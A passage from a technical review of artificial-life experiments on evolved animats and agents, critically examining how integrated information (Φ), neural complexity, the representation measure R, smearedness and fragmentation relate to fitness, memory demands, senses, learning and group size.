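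Mutations that ruin a controller reduce its fitness and could reduce its Φ as a side effect, so it does not follow that selection favoured Φ itself. There is also a problem with how Joshi and colleagues measured Φ. They write that an animat's complexity depends entirely on the transition table of its units, yet they computed the measures from states recorded while the animat moved through mazes. An animat that scores 0.03% makes almost no progress, so its sensor readings probably change little from step to step. If so, its recorded states contain little entropy, and all four measures will be low even if the same wiring could produce higher values in other conditions.

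This concern applies to the correlations too, because a fit animat sees more of the maze. The 2011 results are evidence against its simplest version, that more varied experience is enough to raise Φ. Such experience should also have raised predictive information, which correlated with fitness at only 0.335. But experience could still affect Φ through the correlation between units at one moment, which was much more closely related to fitness. Evaluating every controller on the same fixed set of imposed states would show whether differences in experience explain the correlations.

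### Driven and passive growth of complexity

Biologists debated whether selection favours complexity long before the animat studies. A trend towards complexity is driven if selection favours more complex organisms, and passive if organisms start at the minimum possible complexity and drift away from it. Miconi (2008), in *Evolution and Complexity*, argues that the overall growth of complexity in evolution is best understood as passive.

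*Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity* tested the distinction in Polyworld by running each simulation twice. The first run was normal, and the program logged every birth and death. The second, "lockstep" run began from the same conditions and followed this log. Whenever an agent had been born in the first run, the program mated two randomly chosen agents in the second, and whenever one had died, it removed a random agent. Both runs therefore had the same population size and number of births, but an agent's behaviour in the lockstep run had no effect on its survival or reproduction.

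Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns ran ten such pairs for 30,000 time steps, or about 400 generations. Neural complexity grew faster under selection for roughly the first 4,000 steps, then levelled off. In the lockstep runs it continued to drift upwards, and it overtook the level in the selected runs at about step 7,000. From step 8,000 to the end, complexity was higher without selection, typically 0.33 against 0.275. The significance test is a little lenient, because they applied a one-sided 5% threshold to differences in both directions, but the lockstep runs stayed ahead for more than 20,000 steps.

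Their explanation is that the first agents could not sustain their numbers, so greater complexity helped until the population found a good enough way of life. After that, most changes were harmful, and selection kept complexity roughly where it was. In three of the ten normal runs, complexity jumped after step 20,000, apparently because a better strategy had appeared. *Evolutionary Selection of Network Structure and Function* (2010), a later Polyworld paper, summarises the earlier result as evolution actively selecting for complexity, but omits the long period in which it did not.

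Yaeger compared neural complexity in the same kind of runs with how well the agents foraged. The world had two food patches, one with 80% of the food and the other with 20%. Under selection, the agents had distributed themselves in about these proportions by step 4,000, and the distribution changed little after step 7,000. Foraging thus improved over the same period as complexity rose. In the lockstep runs, the agents never learned to distribute themselves this way, even though their neural complexity ended up higher.

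Yaeger also criticises a common test from palaeontology, which treats a trend as driven only if the least complex organisms become more complex over time. In nature, bacteria can remain simple while selection favours complexity among animals that don't compete with them. The rising minimum in the maze experiments differs because it is the lowest Φ found at each level of fitness, regardless of generation.

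Removing selection raised complexity in Polyworld but made it collapse in the maze. The two systems differ in their measures, genomes and starting points. Polyworld's first agents had nearly minimal networks, and a scrambled Polyworld genome, with about half its bits on, still specifies a moderately complex network. A scrambled Markov brain genome is more likely to lose the rare number pairs that mark its genes, and its gates become noisier as random numbers fill their tables. In *Environmental Influence on the Evolution of Morphological Complexity in Machines*, Auerbach and Bongard (2014) selected virtual creatures for their ability to move. They found that body shapes became more complex than chance would predict, which they interpret as a driven trend.

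Edlund and colleagues hoped that measures like theirs could quantify an organism's functional complexity even without fitness data. The lockstep agents are a reason to doubt this for neural complexity, because an observer with only neural recordings would have judged them more advanced than the agents that could find food.

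## Experiments that change the task, the senses or the group

In a lineage study, the task, the senses and the number of available units stay the same throughout, so it is hard to tell what makes Φ rise with fitness. An experimenter can instead change one of these conditions, evolve animats from scratch and compare the results. Albantakis and colleagues did this in 2014 with a game resembling Tetris.

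### Four block-catching tasks

The animat is three squares wide and sits at the bottom of a world 16 squares wide and 36 high. Blocks fall one at a time, moving one square down and one square sideways at each step. A block that leaves on one side returns on the other. The animat has to catch blocks of some sizes and avoid the rest, using two sensors, two motors and at most four hidden units. The sensors point straight up from its left and right squares, with a gap of one square between them, so only a block at least three squares wide can switch on both at once.

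A single sensor reading never shows which way a block is moving, so all four versions of the game require some memory, but they differ in how much. In Task 1, the blocks to avoid are three squares wide, and the animat can recognise one as soon as both sensors come on. In Task 2, no block switches on both sensors at once, so the animat can only work out a block's size by comparing readings from different steps. Task 3 has four block sizes, but as in Task 2, the animat needs to remember only one step to decide whether to catch a block. In Task 4, the animat must combine readings from at least three steps.

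Albantakis and colleagues ran evolution 50 times for each task. Each run lasted 60,000 generations, with 100 animats whose controllers started without any connections. Fitness was the percentage of 128 trials in which the animat correctly caught or avoided the block. The researchers used IIT 3.0 to calculate Φ and the number of concepts every 512 generations on each line of descent.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
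|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block sizes to catch | 1 | 1 | 1 and 4 | 3 and 6 |
| Block sizes to avoid | 3 | 2 | 2 and 3 | 4 and 5 |
| Need for memory | Low | Intermediate | Intermediate | High |
| Mean final fitness | 94.2% | 94.0% | 82.9% | 79.5% |
| Mean correlation of Φ with fitness | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Mean correlation of the number of concepts with fitness | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
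| Lineages with a perfect final score | 13 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect lineages with Φ = 0 | 7 | 6 | – | – |
| Best score with one hidden unit | 92.2% | 75% | 78.1% | 77.3% |
| Best score with Φ = 0 | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 89.8% |

Each correlation is the average of 50 coefficients, one per lineage. The correlations for Φ are much weaker than in the maze, where the average within a lineage was 0.69 with an earlier version of the measure. In Task 1, Φ barely correlates with fitness. The number of concepts correlates more strongly with fitness in every task, probably because it also includes the feed-forward parts of a controller, which can raise fitness without adding to Φ.

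Comparisons between tasks are more informative than correlations within each task. Tasks 1 and 2 were equally difficult, judging by final fitness, but the animats in Task 2 evolved more concepts (p < 0.001) and a higher Φ (p = 0.019). Task 3 was clearly harder than Task 2 but needed about the same amount of memory and produced similar values of Φ. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't explain the differences in Φ, but the need for memory is consistent with both comparisons.

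Φ was also higher in Task 4 than in Task 1, even though fitness was lower. To compare the tasks at equal fitness, Albantakis and colleagues took the seven fittest lineages from Task 4, whose average score was close to that of all 50 lineages in Task 1. These seven had higher Φ than the lineages in any other task. This result is less convincing than the comparison of Tasks 1 and 2, which used all the lineages, because it compares the best performers in one task with average performers in another.

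The older measures did not track how much memory each task required. In Tasks 1 and 2, sensorimotor information peaked early in evolution and then fell. The first useful circuits connected sensors directly to motors, and hidden units later took over part of the control. Predictive information was the same in Tasks 1 and 2. It was higher in Tasks 3 and 4, where the animats had evolved more hidden units and so could enter more states.

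### Perfect animats without integration

Seven of the 13 perfect animats in Task 1 had a Φ of zero. All seven had the same wiring, with two hidden units that each feed back only to themselves. Five of the six with a Φ above zero shared a different wiring, in which two hidden units feed back to each other. The integrated solution did not need fewer units in this task, and the two solutions evolved about equally often. In one lineage, fitness rose sharply when the network lost its integration.

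Integration was more common among the best animats when the task needed more memory. In Task 2, 16 of the 22 perfect animats had a Φ above zero, compared with all eight animats that scored above 90% in Task 4. But eight is a small sample. If high scorers in Task 4 were integrated only as often as perfect animats in Task 2, all eight would still be integrated about 8% of the time, compared with 0.2% at the Task 1 rate. The best Task 4 animat without integration scored 89.8%, so a slightly lower threshold would have included an exception.

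The trend probably arises because the controllers have only four hidden units. If a controller with two sensors stores past readings in a chain, where each unit copies the one before it, it needs two hidden units for every step it remembers, so four units can hold only two steps. Units that feed back to one another can be reused, and combinations of them can form additional concepts without extra units. With enough units, a controller with a Φ of zero could solve any of these tasks, and Albantakis and colleagues don't rule out such a solution to Task 4 even with four hidden units. Their results therefore show what evolution tends to find with few hidden units, but not that any of the tasks requires integration.

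A second suggested advantage of integrated solutions is that they come in more varieties. Among all perfect animats in Task 1, across all generations, those with a Φ above zero had 341 different transition probability matrices and 332 patterns of behaviour, compared with 60 and 44 for those with a Φ of zero. A lineage with an integrated network could therefore accumulate mutations without losing fitness, which might help if the environment changed. In Task 2 the counts were 920 and 407 for animats with a Φ above zero and 235 and 85 for those with a Φ of zero, but part of that gap is because more than twice as many lineages ended with an integrated solution.

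### Fewer sensors, fewer motors and noisy sensors

How much memory a task requires also depends on the animat's body, so Albantakis and colleagues kept Task 1 but restricted the animat, evolving 50 new lineages for each restriction.

With one sensor permanently off, an animat can no longer recognise a large block from a single reading. Mean final fitness fell from 94.2% to 82.8%, while Φ and the number of concepts rose to about the level of Task 4 (p < 0.001 for both, compared with two sensors). The best score with a single hidden unit dropped from 92.2% to 67.2%, which shows how much more the task relied on memory and less on the sensors. Four lineages still reached 98.4%, one of them with a Φ of zero.

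With one motor permanently off, the animat can still recognise large blocks, but it can move in only one direction and has to coordinate its movements over several steps. Φ again rose (p < 0.001), although mean fitness was only 78.8% and no animat scored above 87.5%. The number of concepts was significantly higher only among the ten fittest lineages. Sensorimotor information fell sharply, as one would expect with only one working motor, but predictive information hardly changed.

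Both restrictions made the task harder and more dependent on memory, so these runs cannot separate the effect of difficulty from that of memory demand. They show that Φ can change a lot even when the blocks and the rules stay the same.

The evidence from noisy sensors is weaker. Each sensor reading had a 1% chance of being flipped, and across all 50 lineages neither Φ nor the number of concepts differed from the noise-free runs. Albantakis and colleagues then selected the 20 lineages that performed best under noise. These had more concepts (p = 0.008), but their main complexes did not differ significantly in size or number of concepts (p ≈ 0.10). Because the number of concepts correlates with fitness, selecting the fittest lineages could produce such a difference even if noise had no effect.

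### When the task changes after evolution

If integrated networks have more alternatives nearby, they should adapt better to a new environment. Albantakis and Tononi (2015), in *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change*, tested this with animats that had evolved to a perfect score within 30,000 generations, some with Φ above zero and some with Φ of zero. They then added blocks of new sizes and let evolution continue for another 30,000 generations. The new blocks fitted the old rule, were neutral to it or reversed it.

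When the new blocks fitted the old rule, the integrated animats lost less fitness at first, recovered faster and were still ahead at the end. Albantakis and Tononi published this in a conference abstract that omits the number of lineages and the size of the advantage, and they report no advantage for neutral or reversed rules. Environments that overturn an old rule are the most likely to test flexibility, so this is limited support for the idea that integration makes animats flexible in general.

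The two groups may also have differed in how many hidden units they used. In Task 2 of the 2014 experiment, half of the perfect integrated animats used three hidden units, while nearly all the perfect animats with a Φ of zero used two. An extra unit could make adapting easier whether or not the network is integrated.

### Learning within a lifetime

The animats described so far adapt only through mutation, and their gates stay fixed for life. In *The Evolution of Neuroplasticity and the Effect on Integrated Information*, Sheneman, Schossau and Hintze (2019) gave animats gates that change with experience. Each of these gates has two extra inputs. When on, one makes the gate more likely to repeat its recent output for the same input, and the other makes it less likely. No teacher provides these signals, so the controller has to evolve its own way of detecting whether an action worked.

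The animats lived on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. An arrow in every open cell showed the way to a goal, so the difficulty was in learning how to move. The animats had four possible actions, and the experimenters varied which one turned the animat left, turned it right, moved it forward or did nothing. Every animat faced all 24 possible assignments and had 512 steps in each to work out what its actions did and reach the goal as often as possible.

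Sheneman and colleagues evolved 200 populations for 200,000 generations and analysed the 13 whose final animats reached the goal at least twice as often with learning as without it. Computing Φ in IIT 3.0 took about 24 hours for one animat at one moment, so they instead used stochastic interaction, the measure that treats every unit as its own part. They calculated it from recorded states and, at several moments in an animat's life, from imposed states.

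On average, both values fell during evolution while the animats got better at the task, the opposite of the positive correlation in the maze. The fall also appeared with imposed states, so it was not just a result of what the animats happened to experience. The value from imposed states also fell within each lifetime as the animats learned, though by less in later generations. Stochastic interaction was slightly higher when learning was switched off in the same animats, which is further evidence that learning reduces it.

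The paper's abstract states the reverse, that a system integrates information better as it improves through learning. The results and conclusions both describe a decrease, so the abstract appears to be wrong. Sheneman and colleagues do find that the lower limit of stochastic interaction rises with performance, as in the 2013 maze study, but they drew this limit by hand.

They suggest that learning streamlines the controller's computation. Another possibility is that learning moves memory out of the units and into the gate tables. While an animat is still finding out which action turns it left, its units must store information about recent attempts. Once it has learned this, the altered gate tables store which action it is. Measuring how much information the hidden units store about recent actions, early and late in life, would test this.

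### Evolving in groups

Other animats can also make a task more demanding. In *How swarm size during evolution impacts the behavior, generalizability, and brain complexity*, Fischer, Mostaghim and Albantakis (2018) evolved animats that had to move back and forth between two rooms through a narrow gate. An animat gained one point for crossing the gate, at most once every 100 steps, and lost 0.075 points for each step it shared a square with another animat. Each animat could sense a wall or another animat directly in front of it. It had four hidden units and two motors that could feed back to the other units. The animats evolved alone or in groups of 18, 36, 54 or 72 identical copies, with 30 runs of 10,000 generations for each size.

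Final fitness fell steadily as the groups grew, because collisions became harder to avoid. The wiring was most complex in the groups of 36, so its complexity did not follow the same order as fitness. Animats from the groups of 36 also performed best on average when tested in groups of other sizes, although their lead over animats from groups of 18 was not significant.

The measure of complexity was the size of the largest set of units that can all reach one another through the wiring. A high Φ requires such loops, but the measure doesn't depend on what the gates do or whether the loops affect behaviour. The statistical evidence is also weaker than the published p-values suggest. Judging by the test statistics, those p-values are one-sided. With two-sided tests and a correction for ten comparisons, the groups of 36 differ significantly only from the lone animats.

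In *How cognitive and environmental constraints influence the reliability of simulated animats*, Fischer, Mostaghim and Albantakis (2020) calculated Φ itself with IIT 3.0, for a wider range of conditions and again with 30 runs per condition. They took the highest Φ among the states an animat entered, whereas the 2014 study took an average, so the values are not comparable. Average Φ was highest in groups of 36 and in groups whose size varied at random. Both averages were significantly higher than that of lone animats, but most other differences between group sizes were not significant.

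A variation on the experiment with groups of 36 helps explain why they differed from lone animats. When the animats could pass through each other without penalty, their fitness, behaviour and Φ were similar to those of lone animats. The presence of others was therefore not enough to raise Φ, and the animats probably needed a reason to react to them. When the animats blocked one another's way, Φ was about the same as with the usual penalty, even if collisions were not penalised.

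Fischer and Albantakis's team also changed the controllers. Reducing the hidden units from four to two lowered both fitness and Φ. Keeping four hidden units but preventing feedback from the motors lowered both even further, and many of these animats had a Φ of zero. Doubling the hidden units to eight did not improve fitness, and calculating Φ for networks that large would have taken too much computation. A tight limit on units therefore doesn't always encourage integration, because with too few units evolution may not find any good solution.

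Animats that could not sense each other, or could not tell each other from walls, never became good at the task and had low Φ. In the 2014 experiment, removing a sensor had raised Φ, but the remaining sensor still gave some animats enough information to score 98.4%.

Adding sensors gave the clearest result. Animats that could sense walls and other animats in front and on both sides scored higher than those with the usual two sensors, in groups of the same size. They also did better in most tests with different group sizes, walls or rules, but most of them had a Φ of zero. The usual animat has to remember what it recently sensed at its sides, whereas these animats could sense their sides directly. As Fischer and colleagues point out, this challenges the view that more general competence needs a more complex controller. It is also a reason not to read the 2015 result as evidence of a general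 link between integration and flexibility.

Lineage tracking alone could not have revealed this, because the senses do not change along a lineage. In these experiments, Φ depended on how much an animat had to remember, given its senses and number of units. A harder task did not raise Φ by itself. A low Φ can therefore mean either that an animat never evolved the circuits its task requires or that it senses enough to do without them.

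## The representation measure R and what evolved agents store about their world

In the block-catching experiments, Φ depended largely on how much an animat had to remember. But Φ does not show what the animat remembers, such as the size of a block or the side it came from. A measure called R is meant to show this. In *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012) define representations as information about relevant features of the environment that an agent's internal states carry and its sensors do not. They argued against the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who proposed in 1991 that robots could behave intelligently without internal representations of the world.

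### Why R leaves out the current sensor readings

Let E be the state of the environment, M the agent's internal states and S its current sensor readings. R is then a conditional mutual information:

R = I(E:M|S) = H(E|S) − H(E|S,M)

The first term is an observer's uncertainty about the world when they can see only the sensors. The second is their uncertainty when they can also see the internal units. R is the difference between the two.

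If R were not conditioned on S, almost any working controller would seem to represent its world, because the world drives the sensors and the sensors drive the other units. Marstaller and colleagues give the example of a digital camera, whose internal state matches the scene only because it copies the light on the chip. If M always equals S, M adds no information about the world beyond what S provides, so R is 0 even when the picture is sharp.

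The maze animat's beacon sensor, by contrast, is off between two walls, whichever way the next door lies. If left and right are equally likely and a memory unit still holds the beacon bit, reading that unit reduces the observer's uncertainty about the direction from 1 bit to 0, so R is 1 bit.

A third case shows why a high R needs careful interpretation. Suppose a sensor S follows a fair coin, a memory unit M holds the previous reading, and the feature of interest E is whether the reading has just changed. Then E = S XOR M, which is 1 when S and M differ. M alone carries no information about E, but M and S together determine it, so R is again 1 bit.

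| Case | I(E:M) | Uncertainty about E given S | Uncertainty about E given S and M | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera: E, S and M always agree | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vanished signal: M equals E, S is constant | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| E = S XOR M | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Marstaller and colleagues also write R as I(E:M) − I(E:M:S), where the last term is the information that all three variables share. This term can be negative, and in the XOR case it is −1. *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence* (Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami, 2018) reports that it is also mostly negative in evolved agents. R is then larger than I(E:M), so an observer usually learns more about the world from an agent's internal states when the sensor states are also known.

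To calculate R, an experimenter records E, M and S at every step and counts how often each combination occurs. Kirkpatrick (2021), in *Optimizing for Mental Representations in the Evolution of Artificial Cognitive Systems*, reduces the calculation to four entropies:

R = H(S,E) + H(S,M) − H(S) − H(E,S,M)

For the XOR case this gives 2 + 2 − 1 − 2 = 1 bit.

### Falling blocks and a blind spot

Marstaller and colleagues tested R on a block-catching task in a world of 20 by 20 squares. The agent is six squares wide, with two sensors on each side of a two-square blind spot. It has to catch blocks two squares wide and avoid blocks four squares wide. Blocks fall diagonally, as in the 2014 game, and each trial lasts 20 steps.

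The sensors can produce eight patterns, but only three identify the block's size, and none shows which way it is moving. A small block directly above the middle of the agent is invisible. The agent therefore has to compare readings from at least two steps, and usually has to move to get a better view.

With 20 starting positions, two sizes and two directions, there are 80 possible trials, or 1,600 situations when each step counts separately. Marstaller and colleagues did not expect an agent to distinguish them all, so they described the world with four yes-or-no features:

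- whether any sensor is on
- whether the block is to the left or right of the agent
- whether it is large or small
- whether it is moving left or right

The sensors alone determine whether any sensor is on, so by definition that feature cannot add to R, and the maximum is 3 bits rather than 4. Kirkpatrick drops the feature from later experiments because agents typically did not evolve representations of it, although under the 2012 definition they could not have done so.

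The choice of features is a weakness of R. Marstaller and colleagues concede that their list reflects what they believed to be important, and that it underestimates what an agent could discover. Adding a feature to E can never lower an agent's R, and the list can include irrelevant features. In Kirkpatrick's example, blocks come in two colours but only their size matters. If the experimenter listed colour, an agent that stored it would have a higher R but would catch no more blocks. Values of R are therefore comparable only between agents evaluated with the same list, and a low value may just mean that the agent relies on something the experimenter did not think of.

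### Does R rise with fitness?

Marstaller and colleagues evolved 200 populations of Markov brains and 200 of neural networks, each with 100 agents, for 10,000 generations. Both kinds of controller had four sensors, ten hidden units, two motors and evolvable wiring. The Markov brains used deterministic logic gates, while each gate in the neural networks passed a weighted sum of its inputs through a smooth S-shaped curve. M included both the hidden units and the motors. In samples of 100,000 random controllers of each kind, the distributions of R and fitness did not differ between Markov brains and neural networks, so any later differences arose during evolution.

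| | Markov brains | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a perfect final score | 18 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Best final score | 80 of 80 | 77 of 80 |
| Rank correlation of R with final fitness | 0.55 | −0.10 (not significant) |
| Sensorimotor information during evolution | Rose, then fell | Rose slightly |

Averaged over the 200 lines of descent, fitness and R rose in both kinds of controller, and the Markov brains ended with higher values of each. Their sensorimotor information fell as hidden units took over part of the control, as in the 2014 experiments. Synergistic information, a simple measure of integration when each unit is treated as its own part, also rose, but unlike R it barely differed between the two kinds of controller.

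Marstaller and colleagues conclude that R increases with fitness whichever kind of controller evolves. This is true of the averages over generations. As in the maze studies, the correlation across the final agents of separate runs is a stricter test, and only the Markov brains pass it. The neural network results therefore don't support the paper's broader suggestion that R should predict an agent's long-term adaptive success.

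The way R was calculated for the neural networks might account for some of the gap between the two kinds of controller, and for the missing correlation. The networks' units take any value between −1 and 1, and Marstaller and colleagues reduced each value to one bit, for below or above zero. Their argument that this cannot bias R holds exactly only when the values are divided into very small intervals. Reducing a unit to one bit can only remove information, so a network that stored a feature in the size of a signal rather than its sign would get too low an R.

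### Stored information that an agent does not use

An agent could store a feature without using it. If the maze animat kept the beacon bit in a unit that no gate reads, R would still be 1 bit, but the stored bit would not help the animat run the maze. *Information-theoretic neuro-correlates boost evolution of cognitive systems* (2015), which uses R to guide evolution, accordingly describes R as "in principle separate from an agent's performance on a task".

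Marstaller and colleagues answer this worry by arguing that if agents with more R are fitter, R reflects information that serves a purpose. This is reasonable evidence about the Markov brains as a group, since selection doesn't favour useless records of a block's size and direction. But a rank correlation of 0.55 accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the rankings, so some agents may store information they don't use, and others may use a little information efficiently. The correlation also doesn't show which of its stored features an agent uses. Experimenters can find that out only by interfering with the units and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

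Neural networks with fixed wiring may store information without making much use of it. Marstaller and colleagues mention unpublished data from an earlier experiment in which R stayed roughly constant in such networks while fitness rose, so R alone could hardly have distinguished the fit networks from the unfit ones. Hintze and colleagues suggest that recurrent networks probably carry some information about the environment from the start, because their design maintains it, and must then evolve to use it. The pattern may not be general, since Hintze and colleagues found in their own 2018 experiment that R rose over the generations in the lineages that reached a perfect score.

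Kirkpatrick's dissertation includes similar evidence from work with Hintze that first appeared in 2020. They evolved three kinds of controller built from mathematical operations:

- a "forest", with one tree of operations for each hidden unit and motor
- a single tree that updates all units at once
- a Markov brain with mathematical operations as gates

In the block-catching task, the single trees had the lowest R and performed worst. The forests evolved a higher R than the Markov brains, but the two performed almost equally well, so the extra information in the forests brought no visible benefit in this task.

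The forests did have an advantage in a second task, which Kirkpatrick takes from *The role of ambient noise in the evolution of robust mental representations* (Kirkpatrick and Hintze, 2019). An agent with five sensors sees a number from 0 to 5, shown by how many sensors are on. After three steps it sees another number, and after three more it must report which was larger. The features for R are the two numbers and their order. Since the first number is gone when the second appears, an agent without memory cannot compare them.

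In another experiment, Kirkpatrick used a search algorithm that sorts agents by R and one other measure, and keeps the best performer in each category. The highest average scores came from agents with an R of 0.8 to 1 bit in the block task and 1 to 1.2 bits in the number task. For three yes-or-no features of the blocks, R could be as high as 3 bits. Any agents the search found with a much higher R did not perform better on average. This suggests that information is useful up to the amount a task requires, and that an R above that amount does not indicate greater competence.

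R can also be high without the agent having learned anything about the world. Mutual information is symmetric, so it does not distinguish an internal state that reflects the world from one that has changed it. If a unit makes the agent run to the right, the block will tend to end up on the agent's left. The unit then carries information about the block's position even if it switched on at random.

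### Which units store which feature

An experimenter can calculate R for one feature and one unit at a time by putting only that feature in E and only that unit in M. Marstaller and colleagues did this for a Markov brain with a perfect score. Its logic uses six of the ten hidden units, some of which work as simple memories. For example, one turns on when the outermost sensor on one side detects a block, and then keeps itself on until another hidden unit switches it off. It can therefore hold a record of the block after the sensor has stopped detecting it.

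Other units in the same controller are harder to label. R shows that some mostly carried information about one feature while others carried information about several, and that these amounts changed over the generations. Marstaller and colleagues reduced the whole controller to a short list of logical rules but still found them hard to understand. For instance, the rule for one hidden unit combines five conditions on sensors, motors and other hidden units.

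Hintze and colleagues applied the method to three kinds of controller, each with ten hidden units, in a similar task with three features. In Markov brains, particular units came to store a block's direction early in evolution and mostly kept that role. In recurrent neural networks, nearly all the units carried some information about direction. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which have separate channels for short-term and long-term storage, fell in between, and the units with the most information kept changing. Hintze and colleagues attribute these differences to wiring, because a mutation in a densely connected network affects many units, whereas a change to one gate in a Markov brain affects only the units connected to it.

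The R values for single units do not add up to the value for the whole controller. Suppose two hidden units each look random but agree when the block is large and differ when it is small. Each unit alone has an R of 0 for size, while the pair has 1 bit. If both units instead store the size directly, each has 1 bit, and so does the pair. A unit-by-unit table can therefore miss a feature or count it twice. Marstaller and colleagues acknowledge that units can store features jointly and that finding the best combination would require a much larger search. Ten hidden units alone can form 1,023 combinations.

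### How far back the information reaches

R normally compares the internal states with the world at the same moment. Marstaller and colleagues also compared them with the world one, two and three steps earlier, still conditioning on the current sensors. In both kinds of controller, R was higher at one step back than in the present, peaked at two steps, and fell at three.

They suggest that the peak reflects the two steps an agent needs to work out which way a block is moving, but this explanation is incomplete. A block's size and direction stay the same throughout a trial, so shifting the comparison by a step or two hardly changes the information about them. The increase must come from the features that do change, which are the block's position relative to the agent and whether any sensor is on. The current sensors don't determine whether a sensor was on two steps ago, so this feature can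 contribute here even though it cannot contribute to ordinary R.

Marstaller and colleagues concluded from the same results that representations build up during an agent's lifetime. This is very plausible, because if a controller starts every trial in the same state, its internal units contain no information about the new block at first, and any they contain later must have accumulated during the trial. But the published values are averages over whole trials, so they don't show how quickly R grows or whether it peaks when the agent makes its decision. Calculating R separately for each of the 20 steps would show both.

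The time shift also exposes a problem with the camera example. In a Markov brain, a hidden unit takes one step to respond to a sensor, so even a unit that only relays a signal holds an old reading. Suppose a small block moves one square per step past two adjacent sensors. If only the right sensor is on, the block may be moving in either direction. A relay unit that shows whether the left sensor was on one step earlier identifies the direction, so it has an R of 1 bit for direction at that moment. Yet the unit stores nothing for longer than one step, and a camera with a one-step delay would have the same R.

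R therefore does not distinguish memory from signals still passing through the network. In this example the agent needs exactly this information, so there is a good case for counting it. R is harder to interpret in larger controllers, where signals pass through several units before they reach the motors. Albantakis leaves open whether memory of the environment should count towards an agent's autonomy, and some of the autonomy measures she compares condition on several past sensor states rather than on the current one.

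R could be changed in the same way, but only within limits. The internal state of a deterministic controller depends only on its starting state and the readings it has received since. If all agents start in the same state and R is conditioned on the whole history of readings, R is always 0. For a language model, the full text context would be such a history. Conditioning on the current reading alone is therefore a convention about what counts as "beyond the sensors", and a different window would give a different value for the same agent.

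### Sensor noise

If an agent has stored what it needs to know, it should cope with a few false sensor readings. Hintze and colleagues tested this with the agents that had evolved perfect scores: 154 Markov brains, 64 LSTMs and 130 recurrent neural networks, each group from 400 runs. At every step, each sensor had a fixed probability of showing a random bit instead of the true reading. As this probability rose, the Markov brains lost the least performance and the recurrent networks lost the most.

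Hintze and colleagues believe that neural networks are more fragile because they spread each feature over many units. The comparison can't isolate the cause, because the three kinds of controller also differ in their wiring, in how they process signals and in whether those signals are binary or continuous. The noise affected the sensors rather than the hidden units, and it isn't obvious why spreading information over more hidden units should make false sensor readings more harmful.

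Kirkpatrick tested the effect of R more directly by comparing Markov brains from ordinary evolution with others from runs that also rewarded a high R. When he added noise after evolution, replacing up to 20% of sensor readings with random bits, the two groups did not differ significantly, even with 800 runs in each, so selecting for more stored information had not made the agents noticeably more robust. But when noise was present during evolution, the runs that rewarded R produced better agents. One of Kirkpatrick's explanations is that noise makes task scores unreliable, so a second measure helps selection identify good controllers. In that case, rewarding R would help the evolutionary search, and the better agents would not be evidence that the stored information itself resists noise.

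Noise also changes R directly. Suppose a memory unit always holds the correct value of a feature that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a sensor shows the same feature. With a perfect sensor, R is 0 because the memory adds nothing. If the sensor shows a random bit 20% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and R rises to 0.47 bits although the memory is unchanged. A higher R in a noisy world may therefore mean only that the sensors are less informative. Testing agents from noisy and noise-free evolution in the same noise-free trials would remove this effect.

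## How memory is spread across units in evolved and gradient-trained networks

Marstaller and colleagues calculated R for one hidden unit at a time. This works well if each feature of the world has its own unit, but it misses features that several units store jointly.

In the smallest case, two memory units, U and V, agree when a block is small and differ when it is large.

| U | V | Block |
|---|---|---|
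| 0 | 0 | Small |
| 0 | 1 | Large |
| 1 | 0 | Large |
| 1 | 1 | Small |

All four rows are equally likely. For each value of U, the block is large in one row and small in the other, so U alone carries 0 bits about size. V alone also carries 0 bits, but U and V together carry 1 bit.

Clifford Bohm, Douglas Kirkpatrick, Victoria Cao and Christoph Adami call this encryption in *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks*. It works like a one-time pad, a cipher that combines a message with a random key of the same length. Here U is the key and V is the coded message, which is meaningless without U.

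### Smearedness and fragmentation

Smearedness is the degree to which information about one feature is spread over many units. Hintze and colleagues calculate it from a matrix M with one row per feature and one column per unit, where Mⱼᵢ is the R of unit i for feature j. The overlap between two units is the smaller of their two values for a feature. Adding up the overlaps for all pairs of units and all features gives the smearedness over units:

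Σⱼ Σ_{i>l} min(Mⱼᵢ, Mⱼₗ)

A second version measures how far single units mix several features. It adds up the overlaps between pairs of features within each unit:

Σᵢ Σ_{j>k} min(Mⱼᵢ, Mₖᵢ)

For example, a unit with 0.2 bits about direction, 0.3 about size and 0.5 about location contributes 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.7 to the second sum. Neither sum corrects for the total amount of information, so doubling every entry in the matrix doubles the smearedness without changing the pattern.

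Fragmentation is the number of units that an observer must read together to recover a feature. For a set of memory units X and a feature Y, it is the size of the smallest subset S that carries enough information:

F_θ(X;Y) = min |S| such that I(S:Y) ≥ θ H(Y)

The threshold θ is the fraction of the feature's entropy that the subset must account for, and θ = 1 requires perfect prediction. If the full set of units does not reach the threshold, Bohm and colleagues set fragmentation to −1. Unlike R, fragmentation does not condition on the sensors, so it also counts information available from the current sensor readings.

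Three ways of storing one bit in U and V show that the two measures respond to different things, assuming the sensors carry no information about that bit.

| Storage | Bits in U | Bits in V | Bits in the pair | Smearedness over units | Fragmentation | Bits left without U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only U holds the bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both units hold a copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
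| Encrypted | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Smearedness uses only the values for single units, so it is high when several units hold copies of a memory and zero when the memory is encrypted across a pair of units. In a matrix of these single-unit values, an encrypted memory looks the same as no memory.

### Searching the subsets

To find encrypted information, an experimenter has to test combinations of units. For a controller with eight memory units, the search goes as follows.

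1. The experimenter records the eight units and the features of interest at every step, and calculates the entropy of each feature.
2. A program calculates how much information each single unit carries about a feature, as a fraction of that feature's entropy.
3. If no single unit reaches the threshold, the program tests the 28 pairs, then the 56 triples, and so on.
4. The search stops at the first subset that reaches the threshold, and the size of that subset is the fragmentation.

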